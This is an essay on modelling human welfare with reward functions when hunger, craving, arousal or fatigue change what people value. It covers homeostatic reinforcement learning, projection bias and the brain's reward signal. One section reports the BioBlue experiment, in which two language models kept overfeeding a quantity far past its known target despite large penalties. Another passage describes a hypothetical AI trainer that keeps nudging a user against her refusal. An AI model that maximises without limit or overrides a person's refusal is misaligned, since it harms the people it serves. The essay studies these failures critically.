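If researchers can't separate hunger from the rest of a person's cognitive state θ, they may be tempted to include all of θ in the description of the situation. One fixed reward function would then take that description as input.

This kind of move is always mathematically possible. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has decided how to score a whole sequence of events, including the changes in the person, an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward function can reproduce the score. Their construction stores the entire history in the situation and gives zero reward until the last step, when it gives the whole score. So Ana's reversal disappearing is not evidence that hunger belongs in the situation, since the same method would remove the appearance of change from a religious conversion or brainwashing.

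The proof assumes a particular way of scoring. When Ana eats, she is hungry at the beginning of the step and sated at the end, so the reward function receives both θ and θ′. The meal is worth 8 by the first and 2 by the second. In Appendix A.5, Carroll and colleagues say that the most straightforward reading uses the state at the beginning and ignores the one at the end. Adding up such values means judging each moment by the person's state at that moment. They call this the real-time reward, and it is one of eight objectives they compare. A modeller who puts θ into the situation and adds up the rewards in the usual way has probably chosen this objective without noticing. Without that choice, the enlarged description leaves open which state to judge by.

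Real-time judgement is fine for lunch but harder to accept in another of their examples, where an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. While tired, she values a nudge at −100. If the trainer nudges her anyway, she becomes energised and values nudges at 100, including those given when she is tired and doesn't want them. Adding up the judgements of each moment gives −100 for the first nudge and 100 for every later one, so over more than two steps the best policy is to keep nudging her. Someone who meant only to record Diana's tiredness as a fact about her circumstances has therefore also decided that her later approval outweighs her refusal.

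Diana disagrees with herself, when tired and when energised, about the same event, a nudge given while she is tired. Ana doesn't disagree with herself in this way. If someone asks her after lunch what she should do at noon tomorrow, she will say that she should eat if she is hungry, and when she is hungry she agrees. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, her case isn't normatively ambiguous, because the policy "eat when hungry, otherwise work" is best from both points of view.

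This suggests a test for whether we can safely treat a state as part of the situation. We ask the person, both in the state and out of it, what should happen while they are in it. If the answers agree, the fixed function leaves out nothing important. If they disagree, using the fixed function resolves the disagreement without justification. The test is imperfect because people can misjudge a state they aren't in, and answers that agree can still be wrong.

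The test also helps with Juechems and Summerfield's objection about exam nerves and a vegetarian's convictions. Most people, nervous or calm, would agree that a good hamburger is wasted on someone about to sit an exam, so nerves can be treated like hunger. The vegetarian's conviction is different, because a committed vegetarian who imagines losing it usually doesn't think that eating hamburgers would then be fine, while the ex-vegetarian at the barbecue thinks it is. Treating the conviction as one more circumstance would automatically make the ex-vegetarian right. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people have target levels for things like moral worth, much as homeostatic models give the body target levels for food and water.

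### Wants that lapse

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction between kinds of desire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, a person may want to go swimming tonight only if they still feel like it then. Ana's desire for lunch is often like this. At eleven she wants to eat at noon, but if she fills up on a colleague's birthday cake at half past eleven, nobody lets her down by not bringing lunch. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley later argued that when the condition of a desire fails, the desire is cancelled, rather than satisfied or frustrated. A desire theorist can therefore agree that a meal is worth less to a sated person without saying that the sated person has lost out.

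Other desires have no such condition. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it doesn't make him happy. If he becomes one, he will dislike the life. His ambition didn't depend on his continuing to feel like writing poetry, so his later aversion doesn't simply cancel it. The vegetarian's conviction is similar, since it would be odd for someone to refuse meat on moral grounds and add that the refusal lapses as soon as they stop caring.

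Even with food, "if I am hungry" and "if I still want it" are different conditions. A patient who has lost all appetite may still want the nurse to bring supper at six and insist that they eat it, because they need to keep up their strength even if they won't enjoy the meal. A model that makes the value of food depend only on hunger would give this supper a very low value, so the situation has to include the body's need for food as well as the feeling of hunger.

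### Mood, craving and chronic fatigue

Hunger is the easy case, but even hunger can have a lasting effect on tastes. Juechems and Summerfield cite a finding that animals which ate a particular food while deprived still prefer it to other food later, when they are sated. Loewenstein suggests that a taste for barbecued chicken may be why its smell makes someone hungry, and that satisfying this hunger probably strengthens the taste. A modeler can treat current hunger as part of the situation, but past hunger will still have helped to form the person's tastes.

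Loewenstein counts moods as visceral factors. A bad mood passes, but it often has no obvious cause and can affect the value of everything at once, so modeling it requires equation (1). If someone in a bad mood will enjoy dinner with friends less, the dinner is worth less to them and the mood belongs in the situation. If they would enjoy it as much as ever but can't believe so beforehand, the dinner hasn't lost any value and their forecast is wrong. They may turn down the invitation in either case.

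Craving can come and go even faster than hunger. Loewenstein notes that a time of day, the colour of a room or a small taste can set it off. But addiction also changes people over the longer term, and Strohmaier and Messerli argue that drugs such as heroin interfere so much with the brain that it would be surprising if no fundamental preferences changed. They say sleep deprivation could do this too. Their argument shows that such changes are possible. But hunger also affects the brain, and few people would conclude that Ana's fundamental preferences change every day at noon, so an effect on the brain isn't enough to establish such a change.

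Stigler and Becker hold the addict's tastes fixed. In their account, heroin produces a commodity called euphoria, and each use makes the user less able to produce it later. Users whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its rising cost take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that users who correctly foresaw all this are better off than if someone had stopped them from taking it. This conclusion about welfare depends on treating everything the drug does to the user's choices as a change in circumstances.

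This is hard to believe of severe addiction. Loewenstein quotes a report that for cocaine addicts on a binge, loved ones, responsibility and survival "lose all significance". A fixed function that copied these valuations would give an addict's family almost no value during the binge, and would count neglecting them as no great loss to the addict. The craving may well make a dose worth more, since the dose brings relief, but that doesn't mean the family is worth less.

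Chronic fatigue raises the opposite problem. It can last for years, and a night's sleep may do little for it, so it doesn't look like a passing state. Suppose a woman who used to love hill walking has been tired for ten years and now spends her weekends at home. A weekend at home is worth 3 to her, a walk was worth 7 when she was rested, and a walk in her present condition is worth 1. If the modeller treats her lack of interest in walking as a taste, staying home is the best weekend available to her, and her only loss is k, the discomfort of being tired. If fatigue is part of the situation, she gets 3 − k where she could have had 7, so the illness reduces her welfare by 4 + k every weekend.

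Both models predict that she will stay at home, but they differ over what she would do if the fatigue lifted. If she would be back in the hills within a month, she never lost her taste for walking and the larger figure is right. If she would still stay at home because she has come to prefer her weekends there, a cure would save her k but not the other 4. She may not know which is true, and a doctor who asks her only whether she misses walking could easily underestimate how much worse off the illness has made her.

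## Reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit

Ana's meal is worth 8 to her at noon and 2 at two o'clock only because we chose those numbers. With a theory from neuroscience, we could calculate them from the condition of her body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the reward from an outcome as the amount by which the outcome reduces a bodily deficit. They wanted to explain how animals learn to keep their temperature, blood sugar and so on within safe limits, and they make no claims about welfare. But their model offers a principled way to put hunger into a reward function. They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward stays as close as it can to its ideal condition. Even so, the reward doesn't measure how well the animal is doing, as we can show with a few lines of algebra.

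### Set point, drive and reward

The model describes the body as a list of regulated quantities, H = (h₁, …, h_N), such as glucose, water and temperature. Each has a set point, h*ᵢ, which is its ideal level. The drive is the body's distance from all its set points together:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the deficits grow. If eating or drinking something changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

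r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and Ana lacks only food. Her drive is then the square of her deficit. If she is 3 units short, a snack of 1 unit lowers her drive from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. If she is only 1 unit short, the same snack gives a reward of 1, while a meal of 3 units takes her 2 units past the set point, for a reward of 1 − 4 = −3. The model therefore explains why food is worth more to a hungry person, and it can give overeating a negative reward.

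In this model, meeting one need is less rewarding when a person also has another. If Ana is 2 units short of food and has enough water, a meal that makes up the deficit gives a reward of 4. If she is also 2 units short of water, her drive starts at about 5.7 and the meal lowers it only to 4, for a reward of about 1.7. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this result because animals that badly need one thing work less hard for others. It is plausible as an account of motivation, but thirst may not make hunger any less unpleasant. In that case, the meal would relieve just as much suffering as it would if she had enough water.

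Other models multiply what a thing supplies by how much the body needs it. In *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, Smith and Read (2018) discuss rats that learned to avoid a lever because it came with a squirt of disgustingly salty water. After drugs gave the rats an appetite for salt, which they had never felt before, they approached the lever before tasting the water again. In Smith and Read's model, a drink's score is the salt it supplies multiplied by the need for salt, minus a penalty for the danger of too much. With a need of 1, a moderately salty drink scores 0.5 and a very salty one −1. With a need of 3, the scores are 1.5 and 1, so the very salty drink becomes attractive but remains the worse of the two. The model gives salt a value in each condition of the body, v(x, a), but has no term for how bad it is to be short of salt,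 k(a).

### Why the two goals select the same policy

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals discount the future, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ less than 1. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once with a minus sign and once multiplied by γ. Collecting these pairs gives

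D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The second bracket is the total discounted deprivation. The animal can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so minimizing this total maximizes the reward.

The best policy can therefore begin with a loss. Keramati and Gutkin apply the model to an experiment in which animals received a distinctive signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which cools the body. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day but hardly at all by the eighth. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. On its own, warming up moves the body away from its set point, but it reduces the total deviation when alcohol follows.

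The proof covers paths that end at the set point, where the last drive is zero. If a path ends anywhere else, the last drive appears only once in the sum, so nothing offsets it and it counts for too much. With γ at 0.9, a path with drives of 4, 10 and 0 has far more discounted deprivation than one with drives of 4, 2 and 2 (10 against 3.8), but it also has a higher reward (3 against 2). A modeller who scored each working day separately could make this error whenever people went home hungry.

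### Two days with the same relief

Even when the theorem applies, the reward can be a poor measure of how a day went. Suppose Ana starts each of two days with a drive of 4. On the first day, she eats at once and stays comfortable. On the second, she gets much hungrier and eats only at the end.

| | Drive at each point | Rewards | Total reward | Reward with γ = 0.9 | Summed drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
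| Early meal | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Late meal | 4, 10, 10, 0 | −6, 0, 10 | 4 | 2.1 | 24 |

Without discounting, the total reward is 4 on both days. It equals the first drive minus the last because the intermediate drives cancel, so the two points at which Ana's drive was 10 make no difference. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which every climb cancels a descent. They offer it as the reason animals discount at all, since an animal that didn't could let its bodily state become dangerous and make up for it later with no loss of total reward. But the day with the late meal is worse because Ana is very hungry for much of it, and it would be just as bad if she were perfectly patient. Adding up the drives ranks the days correctly without discounting, giving 24 for the day with the late meal and 4 for the other.

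Discounting also puts the rewards in the right order, but it makes the difference between the meals look small. The early meal is ahead by 1.9 in discounted reward, whereas the difference in discounted deprivation is 19. The first figure is the second multiplied by 1 − γ, here 0.1, and this scaling matters as soon as Ana cares about anything besides food. Suppose the late meal comes with a benefit worth 3, in the same units. If the benefit is added to the rewards, the late meal is better, by 5.1 to 4. If each unit of deprivation instead counts as a loss of 1, the early meal is still far better, by 0 to −16. With γ at 0.99, any benefit above about 0.2 would be enough to give the late meal the higher total reward. The theorem guarantees the same policy only if the policy affects nothing but the bodily deficit.

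It also provides no basis for comparing people. Someone who starts with a drive of 10 and eats immediately receives a reward of 10. Someone who is never hungry receives none, and neither does someone whose drive stays at 10 for years, because reward requires a change in drive. This model would count the hill walker's chronic fatigue as a loss only once, when she fell ill.

A welfare model therefore needs to count relief and deprivation separately. The direct cost k(a) belongs with deprivation because it applies in every hour of hunger. The drive is a possible but imperfect measure of k(a), which depends on how hunger feels. The ravenous patient who reported no hunger might have had a large drive and a k(a) of zero.

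The pleasure of relief may still count separately. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites evidence that people prefer decreasing discomfort to increasing discomfort, and that their momentary happiness in a gambling task depended heavily on whether recent results had exceeded their expectations. If the first mouthful after a long wait is a pleasure, a hedonist should count that pleasure. The end of the hunger doesn't need to be counted again, because k has already fallen.

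Gershman's own proposal also identifies the best choices without measuring how well a person's life goes. He suggests that people choose goals by how much better than predicted they expect the results to be. When he adds up these expected surprises, the intermediate terms cancel again, leaving the true value of a course of action minus its predicted value. Maximising this difference leads to the same choices as maximising value, as long as the prediction is fixed, but someone who correctly expects a wonderful life would score zero.

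### Does meeting a need add anything good?

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether having more appetites to satisfy makes a life better. In the *Gorgias*, Callicles says that the best life consists in having large appetites and satisfying them. Socrates compares this to filling leaky jars day and night, while a moderate person fills sound jars once and can rest. Callicles replies that a person whose jars are full has no pleasure left and lives like a stone. Socrates asks whether someone who itches and can scratch all day is living happily.

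The homeostatic reward doesn't support Callicles. If a jar loses 5 units and regains them, the total reward is zero, or −0.5 with a discount factor of 0.9. His view needs a reward that counts the filling but not the leak. But the model does have the feature he complained about, because the best available policy is to reach the set point quickly and stay there, after which the reward is zero.

In the *Philebus*, Socrates describes hunger as a disturbance of the body's natural harmony and the pleasure of eating as the restoration of that harmony, which is close to Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward. He also recognises pleasures that don't depend on a painful lack, such as pleasant smells and learning. A theory of welfare that counts only deprivation leaves these pleasures out.

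Christoph Fehige defended a modern version of that ledger for desires in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). In his example, we give Kate a pill that makes her want a certain tree in Sydney to be red, and then we paint the tree red. Fehige thinks this does her no good. On his view, a frustrated desire is bad, but creating a desire and satisfying it is no better than never creating it.

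This view fits pain well, since nobody benefits from a headache followed by an aspirin. It is harder to accept for the people who skip lunch before a wedding dinner, because most people enjoy a good dinner too much to believe that its only benefit is ending their hunger. In Ana's numbers, the meal takes her from −3 to 5. Fehige could count the first 3 units as the removal of something bad, but the other 5 would have to come from something else, such as the taste of the food or the company, or not be a benefit at all. If ending the hunger were the only benefit, the meal would be worth 3 instead of 8, and Ana would do better to work through lunch if she could do so without getting hungry.

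### Sweet taste and actual need

Digestion is slow, so an animal has to estimate what food will do for it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it relies on taste and smell. In their model, the reward depends on the estimated effect, K̂, while the body changes by the actual effect, K. In one experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but not for the same amount of water piped into their stomachs, although both relieve thirst. Saccharin is the opposite case, because it tastes as if it would supply energy but doesn't.

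If reward measured welfare, the piped water would not benefit the animal, even though it relieved the animal's thirst. A measure based on deprivation would count the full reduction in the water deficit as a benefit. For a hedonist, the benefit would depend on whether the thirst had stopped feeling unpleasant and whether the animal had missed out on the pleasure of drinking.

To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very tasty food:

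r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, a food-deprived animal given only plain food ate until it reached its set point. Given tasty food with the same nutritional content, it ate more and settled above the set point. When the drive is the square of the deficit, adding a taste bonus T to the reward for each portion has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount each portion supplies. If T is 4 and K is 1, the animal behaves as though its set point were 2 units higher. Keramati and Gutkin show that the same equation also describes an animal that believes it is 2 units emptier than it is.

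These descriptions predict the same eating but have different implications for welfare. If the animal is wrong about how full it is, the extra food is a mistake. If T stands for enjoyment, the extra food does the animal some good, which may or may not outweigh the harm of being overfed. Keramati and Gutkin call overeating irrational, but they judge it by the stability of the body and leave out enjoyment. Ana's meal at two o'clock is worth 2 to her although she has no need for it, and few people would call her irrational for having dessert. In this model, all of the meal's value and more would have to come from T.

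### Set points for money and morals

Ana's hour of work has no obvious set point in the body. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, an earlier statement of the model, Keramati and Gutkin warned against extending it carelessly to money, social rewards or novelty, because the body doesn't seem to regulate these as it regulates glucose. Juechems and Summerfield do extend it, suggesting that people learn set points for such things as financial stability, moral worth and health, and act to reduce the largest gaps between these set points and their current state. They also suggest that people ordinarily use "wellbeing" to mean keeping all these goals in balance.

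The extension makes sense of some puzzling choices. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. They also describe an experiment in which participants stocked virtual zoos with lions and elephants. Participants generally chose whichever animal they had fewer of, and took account of how many of each were on offer. But the experimenters paid them according to the smaller of the two numbers, so keeping the numbers balanced earned them more money. The experiment shows that people can pursue balance when they are paid to, but not that they treat money or morality this way in ordinary life.

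A target can also explain a choice without making it a good one. Suppose a driver wants to earn 150 a day and makes 30 an hour on busy days and 15 on slow ones. Meeting the target takes 5 hours on a busy day and 10 on a slow one, for 300 in total. Working 7.5 hours each day would bring in 337.50 in the same total time. Stopping at the target closes the gap between earnings and target each day but leaves the driver 37.50 worse off over the two days.

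Another problem with set points for goals is that people can move them. Someone who wants to be a lawyer can close the gap by qualifying or by ceasing to want it. The distance to the goal falls to zero either way, so a reward defined as the fall in distance would be equally large. Giving up an ambition can be wise, but it usually isn't as good for a person as achieving it. Hunger is less exposed to this problem because nobody can decide not to need food.

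Some good things also seem to lack a set point. A person can have too much blood sugar, but it would be odd to say that they had exceeded their ideal level of understanding. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, as when people buy shoes on impulse or linger at a party after doing their social duty.

### Is the brain's reward signal a fit target?

Another proposal is to use the reward function the brain already has instead of writing equations for one. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a 2021 conference poster, Butlin considers whether an AI system meant to benefit people should aim at it. He requires that a life scoring highly on the chosen measure be good for the person living it. He uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate disposition to treat certain stimuli, such as food, sex, some social interactions and injury, as having positive or negative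 value for learning. People build on this disposition when they later learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

Butlin sees reasons for optimism about what a high-reward life would contain. If high levels of social reward require real friendships, such a life would include good relationships as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include knowledge and skill if, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, progress in learning is itself rewarding. His reward function therefore covers more than bodily deficits. By Keramati and Gutkin's measure, the highest-scoring life could be one in which a person is warm, fed and watered but without friendship or learning.

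But he also gives reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory the learner receives reward as an input, so if the learner is a system inside the brain, direct electrical stimulation could produce a very high-reward life. If pleasure is reward, a life of simulated pleasures would also have high reward, yet many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. People may also have several reward functions, since the brain seems to use several learning systems. Or they may have none, if the theory describes human choice poorly.

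de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a way around the problem of stimulation. He distinguishes the signal that teaches the brain from the thing the brain is trying to achieve, which he calls basic value. Light on the retina helps the brain to estimate how far away an object is, but the light is not the distance. In the same way, a burst of reward is evidence of basic value, and a burst from an electrode is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. An agent that understood this would have no reason to press the button. De Font-Reaulx also explains how an honest learner can go wrong. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learner won't arrive at the right values however much experience it has.

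This is a good reason not to read welfare directly from the signal, but it doesn't supply a replacement. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation. His example is Kurt, who pursues holiness. We could explain Kurt's psychology completely even if nothing in the world were holy, so his brain could estimate basic value perfectly without his life going well, and Butlin's test would still apply.

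The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* draws a similar distinction for AI systems, arguing that reward during training mainly strengthens some ways of thinking and that we usually shouldn't read it as a measure of how good an outcome is. A developer might reward a robot for picking up rubbish because this teaches it to notice rubbish, without thinking that each piece it picks up adds a fixed amount of good to the world.

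### Bounded needs in AI systems

In a model of welfare with set points, more food is good only up to a point, but an AI system given such a model may not respect that limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on keeping a quantity near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and the level also moved up or down at random. The model gained 1 point for each unit it added, but if the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of deviation.

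Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well for a while and then drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by 5 units at almost every step, and finished nearly 11,000 units above a target of 100. At the next-to-last step, it gained 325 points for what it added and lost about 110,000 for the excess. It had access to both figures and could have stopped adding, which was the only way to let the level drift back down.

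Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or falling back on a tendency to maximise. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also rewards consumption for its own sake, so it doesn't test only whether a model understands that a need has a limit, although the penalties should have outweighed that reward many times over. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task only ten times per model, chose the published runs to illustrate failures, and gave no overall failure rate. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems. They do show that a system can be correctly told that a need has a limit, act on this for forty steps, and then start overfeeding.

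## How a present state distorts judgement about other times

So far, Ana has known what things are worth to her. But after a large lunch she has to guess what dinner will be worth, and the lunch may affect her guess. When she is hungry, she may eat more than she thinks is good for her. These errors arise in different states, and a modeller who corrects for one can easily make the other worse.

### Actual and desired value

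The second error is the gap Loewenstein described between the actual value, v, which a person's behaviour implies, and the desired value, vᵈ, which the person endorses.

Loewenstein's first proposition is that the gap between v and vᵈ widens as the person's present state intensifies. Suppose Ana thinks a large snack when she is slightly hungry would do her as much good as a small snack when she is ravenous, so vᵈ is the same for both. He predicts that v will be higher for the small snack, and that she will give up more to get it.

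The second proposition is that when people plan for a state they are not yet in, v stays close to vᵈ, because the state isn't affecting them yet and they can give it whatever weight they think proper. Loewenstein thought this weight was usually small. People who shop after lunch can easily leave the sweets on the shelf because the evening's craving, however predictable, doesn't seem real to them.

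Together, these propositions predict impulsive behaviour. For example, Ana resolves after lunch to skip dessert that evening, but then eats it. A third proposition is easier to test because it doesn't involve vᵈ. Suppose a person is indifferent between one biscuit now and two tomorrow. If we make them hungrier by the same amount on both days, Loewenstein predicts they will take the one biscuit now.

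He also thought that people underestimate how strongly a future state will affect what they do. This is different from giving the state little weight, and can have the opposite result. For example, someone who cares little about tomorrow's misery at getting up will readily put the alarm clock across the room, but a person who doesn't expect that misery to keep them in bed will see no need to.

### Two explanations of impulsiveness

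Economists often explain impulsive choices by hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen use a simple version that multiplies all later costs and benefits by β, a number below 1. Their example compares a "virtue", such as fruit, with a "vice", such as a chocolate bar, and sets β at 0.5.

| | Virtue | Vice |
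|---|---|---|
| Benefit in the first period | 25 | 100 |
| Benefit in the second period | 200 | 100 |
| Value when choosing for now | 125 | 150 |
| Value when choosing one period ahead | 112.5 | 100 |

The person plans to have the fruit and then takes the chocolate bar, though their body may be in the same condition both times. The only difference is that β applies to all the benefits when they choose in advance, but not to the immediate benefit of 25 or 100 when they choose what to have now.

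Loewenstein had two objections to this explanation. First, people are especially impulsive when they are hungry, aroused, angry or afraid, but a general discount on the future should affect all choices in the same way. Second, physical closeness matters as well as closeness in time. In experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, children could have a better treat if they waited for the experimenter to come back. They found it harder to wait with either treat in front of them, even the better one, and easier with only a photograph of it. Discounting doesn't explain why seeing the later treat should make waiting harder. Loewenstein's explanation is that the real treat made the children hungrier and the photograph didn't.

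Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found very little time inconsistency when people chose between payments at different dates, and considerably more when they chose when to work. This fits Loewenstein's view that impulsiveness depends on what is at stake. The result also fits discounting, because people don't have to spend a payment on the day they receive it, but they feel the effort of work as they do it.

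### Projection bias

The first of Ana's errors, guessing badly about dinner, has its own formula. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people correctly foresee the direction in which their wants will change but underestimate the size of the change. Let u(c, s) be the true value of c to a person in state s. Someone who is now in state s′ predicts this value to be

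ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′).

α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person correctly predicts what they will want, and at 1 they expect to want exactly what they want now.

Suppose Ana has just had lunch and must decide whether to order a meal for the evening or commit that hour to work. She will be hungry by then, so the meal will be worth 8 to her, but now it would be worth only 2. If α is 0.6, she predicts a value of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. Work is worth 5 to her in either state, so she commits the hour to work and loses 3. She can make the opposite mistake if she is hungry when planning for an hour when she will be sated. She then predicts that a meal will be worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, and orders food she will hardly want.

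With these numbers, Ana makes both mistakes if α is above 0.5 and neither if it is below. The mistakes do her no harm if she can change her mind when the time comes, so the bias matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse. In a 2000 draft of *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin suggested compulsory cooling-off periods for purchases such as cars, because a dealer can get customers excited just long enough to sign.

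The bias also affects Ana's estimate of k, the direct cost of hunger. After lunch, she expects an hour at her desk to be worth 5 if she is sated and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 if she is hungry. She would pay at most 1.2 to avoid an hour of hunger with no food in reach, although hunger will reduce the value of that hour by 3. If we ask her while she is hungry, she offers the same 1.2, which is again too low because she now underestimates how much better she will feel once the hunger is gone. The heroin addicts' prices did change with their state, but they were pricing a dose, and the value of a dose depends on craving much as the value of a meal depends on hunger.

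An observer can't detect this mistake by waiting for Ana to change her mind. In a 2002 draft of the same paper, Loewenstein and his co-authors prove that people with projection bias stick to their plans if their state changes only how well off they are, not how their options compare. Their example is a student who correctly predicts her craving for cigarettes but underestimates how much smoking will damage her health. She quits at graduation as planned, but by then she has smoked more than she would have if she had foreseen the harm.

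Projection bias and hyperbolic discounting both lead people to abandon plans, but they have different implications for welfare. In the discounting model, the person's real preferences change as the moment approaches, whereas in the projection model they are consistent over time and the person is factually mistaken about them. Ana can be wrong about what dinner will be worth to her, and she could in principle learn the right answer.

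### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen tested for this mistake with 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and a less healthy snack, such as crisps or a Mars bar, to be delivered free a week later. Some people chose straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and the researchers promised delivery at one of the same two times. This made four groups of fifty. The table shows the share of each group who chose an unhealthy snack.

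| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when sated |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose while sated | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for their future state, but not enough. We can roughly estimate α by treating the percentages as values and assuming that people chose correctly when they were in the same state as they would be when eating. Sated people choosing for a hungry afternoon moved 30 of the 52 points from 26% to 78%, so their α is about 0.42. For hungry people choosing for after lunch, it is about 0.31. With either figure, Ana would have planned her evening correctly. The calculation is crude, since a percentage of people isn't a value, but it suggests that projection bias about hunger mainly affects decisions between options of fairly similar value.

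When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again. Of those who had asked for fruit, 82% of the hungry people and 62% to 69% of the sated people now took an unhealthy snack. At most 8% of any group switched the other way. Projection bias can't explain the switch to unhealthy snacks, because people who had chosen late in the afternoon for another late afternoon were about as hungry both times and still switched. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. Loewenstein could reply that a snack within reach stimulates appetite in a way that next week's snack doesn't. The experiment can't decide between these explanations, because it used time of day as a proxy for hunger and didn't measure appetite.

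Fisher and Rangel (2013), in *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, found that hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when sated, and sated people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. Because sated people also made errors, hunger cannot be the only source of error. The errors came from how people valued the taste of the food, not its healthiness.

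The 2000 draft also describes a supermarket experiment in which researchers asked some shoppers to eat a muffin before they went in. Items that weren't on the shopping list made up 34% of what these shoppers bought, compared with 51% for shoppers who had no muffin. The hungrier shoppers may have bought food for later as if they would still be as hungry then. But an unplanned purchase isn't always a mistake, and they may have meant to eat some of the food on the way home.

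### Pain and arousal

Similar reversals occur with severe pain, where the stakes are higher than with snacks. Loewenstein describes a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they wanted to avoid it, and most changed their minds once labour had begun. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

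Loewenstein thought the women had given too little weight to their future pain. He added that none of them changed their minds before labour, whereas a hyperbolic discounter should start to waver as the birth gets closer. This is a good argument against a discount curve that steepens gradually, but not against the version with β, which gives special weight only to the present moment.

The reversal also doesn't show which decision was the mistake. The women may have underestimated the pain beforehand, or the pain may have pushed them into a choice they didn't think was best. Both could be true of the same woman, and the timing of her reversal wouldn't settle which of her judgements should count.

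In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) studied the effect of sexual arousal on 35 male students at Berkeley. The main comparison used 24 of them, who answered the same questions on a laptop at home both when aroused and when not, at least a day apart. The scale ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". Asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, they averaged 88 when not aroused and 69 when aroused. Asked whether they would use one even if the woman might change her mind while they fetched it, they averaged 86 and 60.

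The students' beliefs about the risks hardly changed. The average answer on whether a woman can become pregnant if the man withdraws in time was 92 in both conditions. So arousal seems to have changed how much the students cared about the risk rather than what they knew, and giving them more information might not have helped.

Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the students' aroused answers predict behaviour better, but nobody observed what the students did with a real partner. Even if Ariely and Loewenstein are right, a good prediction of what someone will do can be a bad guide to what is good for them. When aroused, the students were more willing to keep trying for sex after a date had said no; their average answer rose from 20 to 45. That is a strong reason not to accept a judgement just because the person makes it in the relevant state.

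### Does hunger affect choices about other things?

Loewenstein predicted that hunger makes people short-sighted about food but leaves their choices about money much as they were. Later experiments disagree on this.

Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people, once when they had recently eaten and once after ten hours without food. Participants chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The researchers calculated each reward's half-life, the delay at which it loses half its value. Hunger cut the median half-life from 35 days to 3 for food, from 90 to 40 for money, and from 40 to 12 for music downloads. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the effect on money and music was about a quarter of the effect on food.

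March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, found that hunger had no clear effect on choices outside food. They tested 70 people twice after an overnight fast, and gave them a protein shake on one of the days. Each day, participants made 190 choices between tasty and healthy foods, 190 between book coupons available at different dates, and 190 about dividing money between themselves and a charity. Participants chose tasty food more often when hungry, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). They weren't significantly less patient about the coupons or less generous to the charity.

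I give more weight to March and colleagues' result because they registered their analysis in advance and paid participants according to their choices, while Skrynka and Vincent used hypothetical rewards.

Any spillover from food to other things is probably small. Neither experiment involved choices for a time when people would be in a different state, so neither tests projection bias.

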